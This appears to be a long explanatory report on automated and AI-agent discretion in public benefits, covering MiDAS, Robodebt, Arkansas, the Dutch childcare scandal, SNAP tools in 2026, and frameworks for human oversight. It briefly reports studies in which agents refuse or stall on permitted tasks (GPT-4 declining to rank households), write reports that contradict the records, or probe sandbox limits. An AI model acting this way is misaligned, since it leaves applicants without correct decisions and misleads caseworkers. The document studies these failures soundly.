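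The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93 percent of its fraud findings were false, comes from a review by the agency and the US Department of Labor. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the system flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The review covered 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965.

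That rate doesn't apply to every case. In 2017, the agency reviewed about 28,000 more fraud findings, and by May it had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had checked, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By August, it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in all and reversed about 44,000, or 70 percent, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Some of these claimants may still have received too much money by mistake. But the agency had punished them for fraud and in most cases could not defend that finding, so the staff reluctance that CSG had wanted to eliminate looks like good judgment in hindsight.

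Claimants did have formal rights. In 2023, a federal appeals court dismissed claims against two of the agency's supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw). The court noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and had 30 days to protest before they lost any money. It ruled that the supervisors had not violated any clearly established law, but did not decide whether the notices met constitutional standards.

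Those rights helped people who learned of the accusation in time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that state auditors found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, and that poor notice had kept people from appealing by the deadline. As a result, too few of the mistaken findings reached human review.

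Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. The state later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### Arkansas: how much help a disabled person needs

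Arkansas pays for aides who help people with severe disabilities live at home. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of care to provide. The state Department of Human Services replaced their decisions with an algorithm called the Resource Utilization Groups system, which placed people in groups according to their answers to a standard assessment and set their hours by group.

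In 2016, federal judge Marshall considered the cases of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. The department had reduced the amount of care approved for each of them. Ledgerwood and others also sued in state court, alleging that the change had cut their hours of care by an average of 43 percent. The court ordered the department not to reduce their hours while the case continued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

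The 43 percent figure applies to the people who sued, and other recipients gained hours. It's also hard to establish how many of the cuts were mistakes. Robodebt and MiDAS made factual errors that a payslip could prove. But a nurse who allowed 40 hours instead of 32 was using discretion in the strict sense, so no document could prove either number wrong. The plaintiffs therefore focused on procedure, arguing that the department had not properly informed the public before it adopted the new rule.

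After the change, an official still visited each home, asked the questions and recorded the answers. But the official could no longer add hours for a need that the questions missed, so seeing that need in person did not help the resident.

The software also contained mistakes. Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that it did not account properly for cerebral palsy, so it miscalculated hours for hundreds of people, mostly reducing them. The lawsuits brought the error to light. A recipient could hardly have discovered it from a letter that gave only the new number of hours.

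### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal: how much a parent should repay

The Dutch tax administration pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the amount after the year ends. Parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. The tax administration decided that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any allowance for that year, where an official might have reduced it in proportion.

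Suppose care costs €10,000, the allowance covers €8,000, and the parent can document paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. The parent has shown that 95 percent of the bill was paid. A proportional rule would reduce the allowance to €7,600, leaving €400 to repay. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay the whole €8,000.

Officials applied this rule to individual files without needing an algorithm, and for years the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed that the law required it. In October 2019, the court reversed its position and allowed proportional reductions, although the relevant wording of the law had not changed. The harsh reading had therefore always been a choice, though officials and judges had treated it as an obligation.

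From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a risk model that learned from past cases to help select applications for staff to check. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the administration had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as an indicator in the model. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), employees who checked a high-risk application received no explanation of why the model had selected it. They had the file and the authority to investigate possible fraud, but the score did not show them what to look for.

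Staff also suspended payments without using a model. In a 2017 report, the National Ombudsman criticized the tax administration for stopping the allowances of more than 200 parents because it suspected their childminding agency. Many parents could not find out which documents were missing, and some repeatedly sent papers that officials failed to process.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice," 2020), the report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, concluded that the tax administration, the legislature and the courts had all contributed. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognized more than 30,000 parents as victims, many of whom had faced demands for tens of thousands of euros.

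### Was the technology to blame?

Many people who have studied these cases blame law and policy more than computers. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina argues that people failed to judge what the machine could do, and that the machine itself did not fail. The Royal Commission seems to have taken a similar view. Only two of the 57 recommendations in its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) appear under the heading of automated decision-making, and most of the others concern matters such as legal advice, the budget process, tribunals and the conduct of public servants.

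Good evidence supports this view. In 2015, before the online system existed, the Australian department ran a manual version of Robodebt. Staff handled the cases but still used the unconfirmed tax data to claim a debt when a recipient didn't respond. Michigan's examiners followed the same logic trees as the computer.

The Dutch case supports the argument more strongly, because officials could read the files and judges could hear from the parents, yet both still enforced the all-or-nothing rule. Giving those parents a caseworker instead of a computer would not have helped unless the caseworker could reduce the debt and knew they could. Internal criticism was not enough either. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax administration, warned that some of the parents had been treated unlawfully and deserved compensation, but her superiors did not act. Australian lawyers had also objected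 to averaging, without success.

Automation greatly increased the number of people a bad policy could reach. The Australian department had investigated about 20,000 files a year before it began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. Its initial plan covered 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken more than 43 years to investigate at the old rate. When an officer had to investigate each case, the cost of the officer's time limited the damage and led the department to look first at the files most likely to contain a real overpayment.

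Some of the errors were purely technical. As well as averaging income, Robodebt's online system sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name did not match. The mistake about cerebral palsy in Arkansas was also technical, as no minister or judge had decided that people with the condition should receive less care.

The agencies therefore adopted harsh rules for policy reasons, and software accounts for much of the scale and some additional errors. The two are hard to separate in Robodebt because the savings that made the policy attractive depended on automation. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, an earlier judgment in the same case, found that senior officials and the minister should have realized that many benefit recipients don't earn a constant income. Compliance officers dealt with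 such people every day, but the scheme removed the officers from the decisions. The commission later recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programs.

The commission also wanted agencies to publish the rules in their software so that independent experts could examine them. This would have helped in Australia, where a calculation as short as the one above reveals the problem with averaging. It would have helped Dutch parents less, because the courts already knew about the all-or-nothing rule and approved of it.

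### Food assistance in 2026

American states now face a similar choice in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy groceries. The federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits, while the states run the program. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025, ties part of the cost to each state's payment error rate, according to Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions*. States with rates above 6 percent will have to pay up to 15 percent of the cost of benefits. Michigan's rate was nearly 10 percent in the latest figures reported in Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*.

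The rate counts payments that are too high or too low, but not wrongful rejections. For example, the mother of two has an average income of $315 or $420 a week, depending on whether the office counts the week she spent in the hospital. If her caseworker approves benefits and a reviewer later decides that $420 was correct, the state has made a payment error. If the caseworker rejects her and $315 was correct, the family loses its food assistance, but the state's error rate doesn't change.

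A state that cared only about its error rate would therefore reject every doubtful case. In practice, rejected applicants can appeal, federal rules restrict who may decide a case, and federal reviewers check denials under a separate measure. But that measure doesn't affect the state's share of the cost, so the financial pressure still favors rejection. Designers who build software to reduce payment errors will face the same pressure, even if nobody tells them to reject more people.

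The pressure varies by state. Congress postponed the cost share by up to two years for states with particularly high error rates, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities in *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*. The center, which opposes the cuts, warns that some states may take benefits away from people or leave the program.

Several states have turned to AI. Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor* reports that Florida's legislative leaders set aside $4 million for a SNAP contract with an AI vendor. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. In late November, Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reported that states were spending millions of dollars on untested systems.

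Michigan's health and human services department already uses an AI tool to check SNAP cases before it pays benefits. In March 2026, its chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. He hoped the tool would eventually scan every case and direct staff to those most likely to contain an error. The tool runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform for building AI applications, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The department says the tool flags discrepancies and its eligibility staff make all decisions.

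This design is more cautious than that of MiDAS, which could accuse a claimant and seize a tax refund without human involvement. But the department has released little evidence of how well the tool works. Knezek said the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months, and that about 1,500 case reads had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, or roughly $100 per case. Someone still has to confirm that the flagged payments were errors, and the total doesn't show how many flags were wrong or whether the tool found underpayments as readily as overpayments.

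Checking cases before payment may miss the mistake that hurts applicants most. If the tool reads only cases that staff are about to approve, it can stop a payment but can't detect a wrongful denial. A state could then report fewer payment errors while eligible families lost their benefits.

Knezek also told the senators that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud." The payment error rate doesn't measure fraud, and many errors are honest mistakes by applicants or staff. MiDAS similarly treated discrepancies as signs of fraud. Fraud is also much harder to detect accurately because it is rare, as the law professor Michele Gilman told States Newsroom. If 100 out of 10,000 households commit fraud, a tool that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest households will accuse 495 innocent ones, and about 85 percent of its flags will be false. Payment errors are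 more common, so they are a more realistic target.

When reporters asked about safeguards, the department described its privacy protections and said it used approved software in a secure system. These measures protect applicants' data but don't show whether the tool reads a complicated file correctly. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has requested the department's records to find out whether the tool makes more mistakes on complex applications or those from people whose first language isn't English, and whether Michigan obtained the necessary federal approval. In the testimony and statements reported so far, the department has not given an accuracy rate or the number of eligible households that lost benefits after a flag.

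## How AI agents use the judgment left to them

Robodebt and MiDAS applied choices that people had made before the cases arrived. An AI agent interprets its instructions and the facts while it handles a case. When a claimant did not answer a questionnaire, MiDAS recorded fraud. An agent with the same file could notice that the questionnaire went to an account the claimant had not opened for years, and send a letter to her home before deciding whether to record fraud.

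In the mother's food-assistance case, the agency can put the legal phrase "reasonably expect" straight into the agent's instructions, so designers would no longer need a formula for it. The agent works out whether the week in the hospital should count. This is artificial discretion, in which an AI system exercises discretion, or helps to exercise it, in place of an official. Designers still choose how to set up the agent, but they often can't predict how it will treat a particular file.

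### Who shapes an agent's judgment

The company that develops the language model influences the agent's judgment through training. Training affects what the model treats as the ordinary meaning of "good cause" and how readily it accepts a statement without proof, such as the mother's word that she was too ill to file for eleven days. A general tendency to doubt or believe people would affect every applicant who files a late income report, even if nobody at the company had thought about such reports.

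Agencies can't easily inspect this influence, and it can change without notice. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) asked several models who qualifies under various sets of rules. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 questions wrong in one set and repeated each mistake in ten further attempts. In April, under the same model name, it got only one wrong. This was an improvement, but an agency that approved the model in March would have been running a system that behaved differently a month later.

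A vendor or the agency's own technical staff connects the model to tools and documents, which determine what the agent can find out and do. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of ten models on current Australian clinical policy, every model became more accurate when it could search the web. Tools also determine whether an agent can ask for help. If it can send messages, it can ask the mother for a doctor's note about the eleven days. Otherwise it has to decide from the file alone or stop.

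The agency writes the instructions. It can tell the agent to request evidence before refusing anyone, to accept a hospital stay as good cause, or to send certain questions to a caseworker. Officials control these instructions more directly than the training or the tools, and could publish them. But an instruction to request evidence has no effect if the agent can't send a message, and two models may follow the same instruction differently.

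### What agencies had let agents do by late 2026

Many publicly announced systems answer questions. In May, Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, announced a SNAP pilot with Anthropic. Its first tool, the SNAP Policy Navigator, looks up federal, state and county policy for caseworkers. A caseworker can ask how a change in a client's income might affect benefits and get a plain-language answer with sources and suggested next steps, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026). Jana Rhyu, a vice president at Code for America, said the tool clarifies policy and leaves the eligibility decision to the caseworker.

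That division is harder to keep in a doubtful case. If the mother's caseworker asks the tool whether an unpaid week in the hospital counts toward expected income, the answer determines whether the family qualifies. The caseworker can check the sources, but the tool exists because caseworkers have little time to look things up. The partners also plan tools that review eligibility documents and draft letters to recipients. Their announcement included no accuracy figures.

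Caseworkers may also stop using such a tool. In its own pilot of a caseworker chatbot, the company Nava found that use declined over time and varied by site. Forty percent of survey respondents said they were likely to recommend the chatbot to colleagues. Too few people took part to establish whether it made their work easier.

Other systems interact with residents. According to Code for America, Maryland and Anthropic have deployed an agent to guide people through benefit applications. Axios reports that some states have Medicaid chatbots and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims. Federal regulators have approved virtual agents for SNAP, within legal limits on who may decide a case.

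Some systems prepare cases for officials, as Michigan's case reader does. Washington, D.C., is adopting software that matches records belonging to the same person. Code for America estimates on its *social safety net* page that this could eventually save caseworkers more than 600 hours a month. Medicaid agencies have a more urgent reason to automate, because new work requirements mean they must recheck millions of people's eligibility by January 2027. Six had committed to using AI by September 2026 and 21 more were considering it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026).

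The same article summarizes advice from the researchers Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy. They think language models are good at finding a specific fact in a scanned payslip or a clinician's handwritten notes, and that AI could approve clear cases automatically. They consider it riskier to let AI decide who is "medically frail," because the federal standard asks whether a condition significantly impairs someone's ability to work. But finding a fact sometimes takes judgment too. The mother's pay varies widely from week to week, so a model that extracts her "usual" pay has to judge what counts as usual.

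There is much less evidence of agents deciding cases. At the Kansas Department of Labor, machines now handle "auto-adjudication" while employees concentrate on cases that need human judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). The article doesn't specify which decisions this covers or whether a language model makes them, and rule-based automation could do the same job. Florida plans to use AI to review SNAP recipients, but legislators were still questioning the plan in August, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026).

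Published accounts from outside the United States are scarcer. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) describes a European university that deployed a language model to advise on admissions. In Britain, the company Aethis is running an immigration pilot in which its software prepares eligibility assessments for solicitors, who make the decisions. The software has therefore not replaced any immigration officials.

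Agents have therefore taken over parts of officials' work, such as looking up policy and reading documents. None of the agencies above has announced that a language model refuses or cuts benefits without a human decision. Actual use may go further than announced, since staff can use AI without an official project. Kozachek and Srivastava cite a survey in which 45 percent of British public-service professionals reported that people in their area of work used generative AI, but only 32 percent reported clear guidance.

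More than half of US federal agencies are planning pilots with AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026). Fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing these agents, and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting one down.

### What agents do with an open instruction

Public employees often give vague instructions, such as "have a look at the proposals." In *Read and Ignore*, published in November 2026, Kozachek and Srivastava tested what agents do with such instructions. They built four sets of files, for a city's participatory budget (in which residents help decide how to spend public money), a hospital's quarterly ward plan, a college course catalog and a program for monitoring waterways. A specialist in each field checked that the files were plausible.

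Each set contained unresolved issues, such as a pending review, a gap in the records, or an inequity visible only by comparing several files. Only the agent changed anything during a run, so the researchers could attribute every new file to it and check the file's figures against the records.

They gave ten models four prompts in each setting and ran each combination 15 times, for 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps each. Three prompts were open-ended: "Do what you want," "Explore the environment and decide what to do," and "You have no assigned task." The fourth asked for a short text file summarizing the files in the directory.

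With the open-ended prompts, agents read the records in 96.9 percent of runs but produced a file or a self-chosen task in only 18.7 percent. With the explicit task, they produced something in 86.0 percent of runs but read the records in only half. The wording of the task may partly explain the lower reading rate, since an agent could describe the folders without opening every file. Still, a manager who asked for a summary would expect its author to have read the material.

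| How the open-ended runs ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| No file, and the agent continued until it reached the step or time limit | 80.3% |
| No file, and the agent stopped after reading at least five records | 2.7% |
| Only filler, such as a file containing "hello world" | 6.3% |
| At least one file with checkable content, all of it correct | 9.3% |
| At least one file that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

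Doing nothing is a defensible response to being told "You have no assigned task." In 32.4 percent of the open-ended runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction. But the researchers had given it no tool for contacting anyone, so they counted runs that would have ended with a question as inaction. An agency that left out such a tool would have the same problem with real cases.

The researchers later added a prompt closer to ordinary office work, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models behaved much as before. They mentioned at least one piece of unfinished business in 59 percent of these runs but worked on one in 3.1 percent.

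The tenth model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on unfinished business in 87 percent of its runs. In 35 percent of runs, it wrote a file that contradicted the records, which no other model did under this prompt. Most of the others avoided such errors largely by writing very little.

In a benefits office, these failures would need different checks. If an agent reads the mother's file and does nothing, her benefits stay cut until someone notices. If it writes a fluent report with the wrong income, the caseworker has to compare the report with the payslips or risk basing a decision on the error.

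Results varied far more by model than by setting. Under the open-ended prompts, Google's Gemma 3 12B produced nothing in any run, while Apertus 8B produced something in 90 percent of runs, though more than half of its runs yielded only filler. Across the four settings, the rate ranged from 17.6 to 20.4 percent.

Changing the wording of a prompt had less predictable effects. In 60 percent of runs under the original prompt in the college setting, the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction. Under two rewordings with the same meaning, it wrote this in none of the runs for one and all of the runs for the other, though each rewording was run only ten times.

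The university used the test to choose its admissions assistant. Data-protection requirements and a preference for open models had limited the choice mainly to Apertus and a small model from the French company Mistral. The university chose the Mistral model, one of the least productive in the test, because none of its files contradicted the records or consisted of filler.

The researchers also compared the results with 1,000 earlier runs in an almost empty environment. The models had produced something in 16.0 percent of the open-ended runs there, so realistic files barely increased their output. The files did reduce attempts to test the environment's limits by 60 percent. Such attempts were rare, and most involved only working out which software the researchers had blocked.

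These rates are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026. The panel consisted mostly of small or older models, chosen for variety on an academic budget, and no new documents or messages arrived to prompt the agents to act. Stronger models would probably complete more of the work, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that agencies should also check whether that work is correct. Agencies could run the test on their own files, since testing one model in one setting cost about $3.

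### Tests on administrative decisions

Simpson and colleagues tested models on questions closer to an official's work. On 43 questions about the English-language requirement for UK immigration, the leading models made no mistakes. They had more trouble with exceptions to exceptions. For example, a program might end benefits for a late report unless the applicant was in the hospital, but not allow that exception if another adult in the household could have filed the report.

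The 68 questions that Claude Opus 4.6 struggled with came from an invented law on spacecraft certification. All seven of its errors in March were wrongful refusals. When the researchers added instructions to check each exemption separately, wrongful refusals fell to four, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20.

An agency could therefore make its agent more generous without making it more accurate. If the same thing happened in SNAP, a state focused on its payment error rate would prefer the original instructions, because wrongful refusals don't count toward that rate.

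Simpson and colleagues propose using a language model to translate the law into formal rules, which conventional software then applies. Their software gave the expected answer in all 225 test scenarios. They acknowledge that this follows from running the rules exactly as written, so it doesn't show that the rules interpret the law correctly. They have a commercial interest because their company, Aethis, develops the software. The approach would suit an age limit, but a standard such as "good cause" would still require judgment from whoever approves the translation.

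Repeating a question reveals only some errors. Opus, for example, gave the same wrong answers every time. In *AusClinBench*, two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 answers, or 97.2 percent. If a benefits agent were equally consistent, about 28 of every 1,000 applicants would get a different answer the second time.

The ten models had more trouble when the questions were reworded, giving consistent answers between 67 and 93 percent of the time, although this test had only 15 questions. Most models kept a correct answer after a one-line challenge, but one abandoned it 20 percent of the time, and an agent like that would favor applicants who know how to argue.

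Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, studied which homeless households should get help first, a question that leaves more room for discretion than these tests, which had correct answers. They used real questionnaires from St. Louis and ran two small models on their own computers to protect people's privacy. Each model compared pairs of households, and the researchers combined its choices into a ranking, then repeated the whole process.

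The two rankings from the same model were often very different. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 across models and groups of households, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A household's position could depend heavily on which run the agency used.

Unanswered questions also affected the rankings. For single adults, a missing answer about current living arrangements was among the most influential features in both of one model's rankings, but it moved people up in one and down in the other. The effects were small, but neither makes sense without knowing why the answer is missing. A caseworker could ask the person, whereas these models had to choose between households with the information they had.

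Larger models were more consistent on a simpler task. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of household profiles and asked them to choose from each pair ten times. Each model usually made the same choice for a given pair, and the choices overall resembled those of members of the public. GPT-4 initially refused on the grounds that it was not qualified to decide. The researchers repeated the prompt until it chose, which was reasonable in an experiment but would be a bad way to handle such a refusal in a housing office.

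Pokharel and colleagues also checked whether the small models' rankings predicted who actually received intensive housing help. The rankings predicted this poorly. So did the official scoring systems, though they had some predictive value for single adults. Because placements also depend on vacancies, a mismatch with caseworkers' decisions doesn't prove that a model's ranking was bad. Large differences between two runs, however, are a problem whichever ranking is better.

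An applicant who is correctly refused still needs to know what to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations of 210 denials that each had several causes. Gemma 3 12B mostly cited genuine causes, with a precision of 0.90. But it often omitted others, so correcting everything it cited would have reversed the denial only 23 percent of the time, and 7 percent in programs such as SNAP, student aid and housing assistance.

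If the mother's notice mentioned only her late report, she could prove good cause and then lose again because of her income. Asking Gemma for every reason raised its overall success rate from 23 to 84 percent. This fix takes little effort, but the figures come from a small model, and an agency would need to test its own model.

### Cases the policy did not foresee

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argue in *Street-Level Algorithms* that officials and algorithms differ most in unusual cases. An official who meets a new situation can reconsider what a rule means before deciding. An algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned and can change only after feedback, often about a mistake.

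One example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photographs, the company made an exception. Its moderators then had to decide whether the exception applied if the baby wasn't eating, or if the child was older. They discussed the purpose of the rule and adjusted it. Facebook later used algorithms to detect nudity, which classified new photographs according to their training without any such discussion.

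The argument applies better to the classifiers of 2019 than to an agent that can read a whole file. Before deciding, an agent can consider why a program has a reporting deadline, read the hospital letter and ask about the eleven days. It can also respond, without retraining, to a circumstance that no designer foresaw.

An AI agent may not carry what it works out in one case into the next. Officials remember how they settled a difficult question, and their colleagues may hear about it. Unless the agency saves the agent's reasoning and gives it access to earlier decisions, the agent starts the next case with only the same model and instructions. It might excuse one mother but not another on the same facts.

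The agent also has to recognize that a case is unusual. Opus repeated its wrongful refusals without correcting them. Whether an agent's confidence can warn of such errors is a separate question. Even when an agent recognizes a problem, it may not act on it. Most of the models in *Read and Ignore* identified unfinished business far more often than they worked on it.

Officials don't always use their ability to reconsider, as the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal showed. Alkhatib and Bernstein describe what a thoughtful official can do, but a fair comparison with an agent would also include officials who have only a minute per case or whose superiors discourage exceptions.

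### Indifference and uniformity

In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that AI systems in public administration are often more like frontline officials than neutral tools or policymakers, so it makes sense to ask about their moral dispositions, meaning how they tend to respond to the people whose cases they handle. In her view, they often act as indifferent bureaucrats, which can make the dispositions within an agency too uniform.

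Zacka lists indifference as one of three ways frontline work can go wrong, alongside the excesses of the enforcer and the caregiver. He argues that good officials stay responsive to several values, while daily pressure leads them to commit to one part of the role and neglect the rest. But officials in the same office may commit to different parts. In Michigan, some employees were reluctant to accuse people of fraud, which counterbalanced the agency's harsher policy until MiDAS removed those employees from the decision.

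The charge of indifference fits software that has no field for a hospital letter. It fits an AI agent less well, because the agent can read the letter, give it weight and ask a relevant question. But the agent may also read the letter without it affecting the decision. An agency could test this by running the same case with and without the letter and checking whether the outcome changes when it should.

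Some models also seem to favor certain households over others. When Pokharel and colleagues gave the eight larger models only a prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 consistently gave priority to households at higher risk, while the other seven consistently favored those at lower risk. Caseworkers and voters disagree about which approach is right, and an agency could adopt one of them merely by choosing a model.

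The evidence therefore supports Vredenburgh's concern about uniformity more strongly than her description of the systems as indifferent. The smaller models' inconsistent rankings don't restore the variety she values, because random differences between runs don't represent different views about what people deserve. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that well-designed AI should support officials' own moral agency without transferring it to other organizations. If an agency lets a model decide what counts as "good cause" without explaining which reasons the agency considers good, it transfers part of that judgment to the model's developer.

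Uniform decisions would have helped the Dutch student whose grant was smaller because she could sew, but they would also make an agency's bad tendencies harder to escape. A family that meets an unusually strict caseworker may get a more sympathetic one at the next renewal, but if the whole agency uses one model with the same instructions, the next review will probably be just as strict.

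## Frameworks for dividing judgment calls between machines and people

An agency can divide a single case between an AI agent and a caseworker. For example, the agent could read a mother's payslips, and the caseworker could judge her excuse for a late report. Some frameworks assign tasks by difficulty, while others start with who must answer for the result. The two approaches often lead to the same division of work, but they differ on choices that are easy to make and impossible to prove right.

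### Sorting by the task

Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) introduced the term "artificial discretion" in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*. The term covers both AI that augments an official's discretion, such as a risk score that a caseworker consults, and agents that decide alone. Young and colleagues compare people and machines task by task, where a task is a single use of discretion to make a decision. A task in this sense is close to a judgment call, so one benefits case can contain several, some better suited to software than others.

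These frameworks compare the machine with an unaided official in the same situation. Officials may misjudge whether a child needs foster care, decide differently when tired, or steer contracts to political allies. An AI system that makes mistakes could still be an improvement if officials make more.

Tasks differ in how much discretion they need, and issuing a parking ticket needs little. A police officer who intervenes in a domestic dispute follows procedures but can respond in many more ways, and designing a new program is largely open-ended. Young and colleagues recommend automating tasks that need little discretion. They prefer that officials decide with AI support when a task is less structured, data are scarce or a good outcome is hard to define. They cannot say at what level of discretion people become more effective than machines, and they advise agencies to experiment cautiously.

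They also allow automation where the quality of officials' decisions varies widely. This exception could apply to many of the cases the rule covers, because officials tend to differ most on tasks that leave them the most discretion.

To compare the two kinds of discretion, they use five criteria from Salamon's (2002) work on the tools of government.

| Criterion | How artificial discretion compares with an official's |
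|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Often better on tasks that need little discretion, uncertain on the rest |
| Efficiency | Better on any task the system can complete, because each extra decision costs little |
| Equity | A concern where systems learn from administrative data; an agency should compare the results with full equality and with what officials achieve |
| Manageability | Gives elected officials more control, but tempts agencies into overcomplicated programs because software is so easy to scale up |
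| Political feasibility | Depends on whether the public considers the use legitimate, which remained an open question at every level of discretion |

The criteria have no fixed weights. Machines always score better on efficiency, so that criterion can't help an agency divide tasks. Young and colleagues warn against giving cost savings too much weight. Effectiveness depends on what the agency measures, as the SNAP payment error rate shows.

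Justin Bullock, one of the three, published a simpler scheme the same year that sorts tasks by complexity and uncertainty. Under this scheme, AI should dominate tasks that are low on both, meaning routine tasks that rarely depart from normal procedure, and officials should dominate tasks that are high on both. Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique*, a summary of Bullock's article, gives student-loan applications and red-light violations as examples of work that computers have automated. At the other end, firefighters and police officers arrive at unpredictable scenes, where technology can add to their discretion.

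*Artificial intelligence, task complexity and uncertainty* (Nzobonimpa, 2023) applies Bullock's scheme to public services but, to keep the contrast clear, leaves out tasks that are high in complexity or uncertainty but not both. Much of the work in a benefits office is of this kind. Whether the mother was still too ill to file during the eleven days at home is a simple question with an uncertain answer. Calculating a tax bill can be complicated but predictable, and the Dutch tax administration automated most of that work years ago, so complexity alone is a poor reason to keep a task with a person.

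Dividing tasks between AI and people may also change the organization. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) studied health insurance auditing and policing and found that AI's effect on discretion does not rise or fall steadily as organizations move from street level to system level. They also suggest that AI could speed up this shift, even in organizations that had resisted it. An office that gives AI only its easiest tasks may later reorganize the remaining work around the software.

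### Sorting by who answers for the result

Officials with more discretion make more varied decisions, which are harder for supervisors to check against a common standard, so scholars often describe discretion and accountability as a trade-off. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI can increase both. It can give a caseworker the relevant history and options quickly enough to tailor a decision, and keep a record that a manager can review. They call the result "accountable discretion."

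In the mother's case, an agent could collect her earlier reports and find similar excuses that the office had accepted. The caseworker could then excuse the delay and record the reason, and a supervisor could check whether other households had been treated the same way. Agencies have less reason to forbid exceptions when they can review them this easily.

Goldsmith and Yang give examples with mixed results. In the Swedish municipality of Mölndal, software took over routine eligibility checks for social assistance, which left caseworkers more time for clients. In Malmö, similar tools allowed more frequent follow-up meetings. Caseworkers also helped design the automated rules. But caseworkers at Danish job centers reported that scores predicting long-term unemployment encouraged them to concentrate on easier clients. In Brazil, better records made environmental police more accountable, but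 officers began to prioritize what their dashboards measured, such as the frequency of patrols, over their own reading of a situation.

The paper is mainly conceptual, and its authors call for empirical tests. The Swedish result also depends on what managers do with the time saved. If Lipsky was right that demand for public services absorbs extra capacity, caseworkers may eventually get more clients instead of longer meetings.

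Goldsmith and Yang are optimistic about AI but want human judgment to remain the final authority. They advise agencies to set the limits of AI's role by considering what is at stake in a decision, whether they can reverse it, and what ethical questions it raises. Officials should also be able to question or override the system without penalty.

Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson reach a similar position in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) by asking who can bear responsibility. They warn of "ethics sinks," arrangements in which responsibility disappears because people attribute it to something that can't bear it. An agency can hold employees responsible partly because they care about their jobs, status and freedom. A developer can make an AI system respond to penalties, but whoever controls the system can just as easily remove that response or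 delete the memory it depends on. The argument would apply even to a very capable system that made no mistakes.

Their framework has three steps:

1. **Keep clear and just lines of human accountability.** The people who take the blame must also have had the freedom to decide otherwise.
2. **Ensure that people can verify the system's work.** They need not understand the inside of the model, but they must be able to check what it produces. If a system lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both documents.
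3. **Use AI only where it does not weaken legitimacy or stewardship.** Legitimacy here means faithfully carrying out the laws that elected representatives pass. Stewardship means keeping public institutions stable and capable over the long term.

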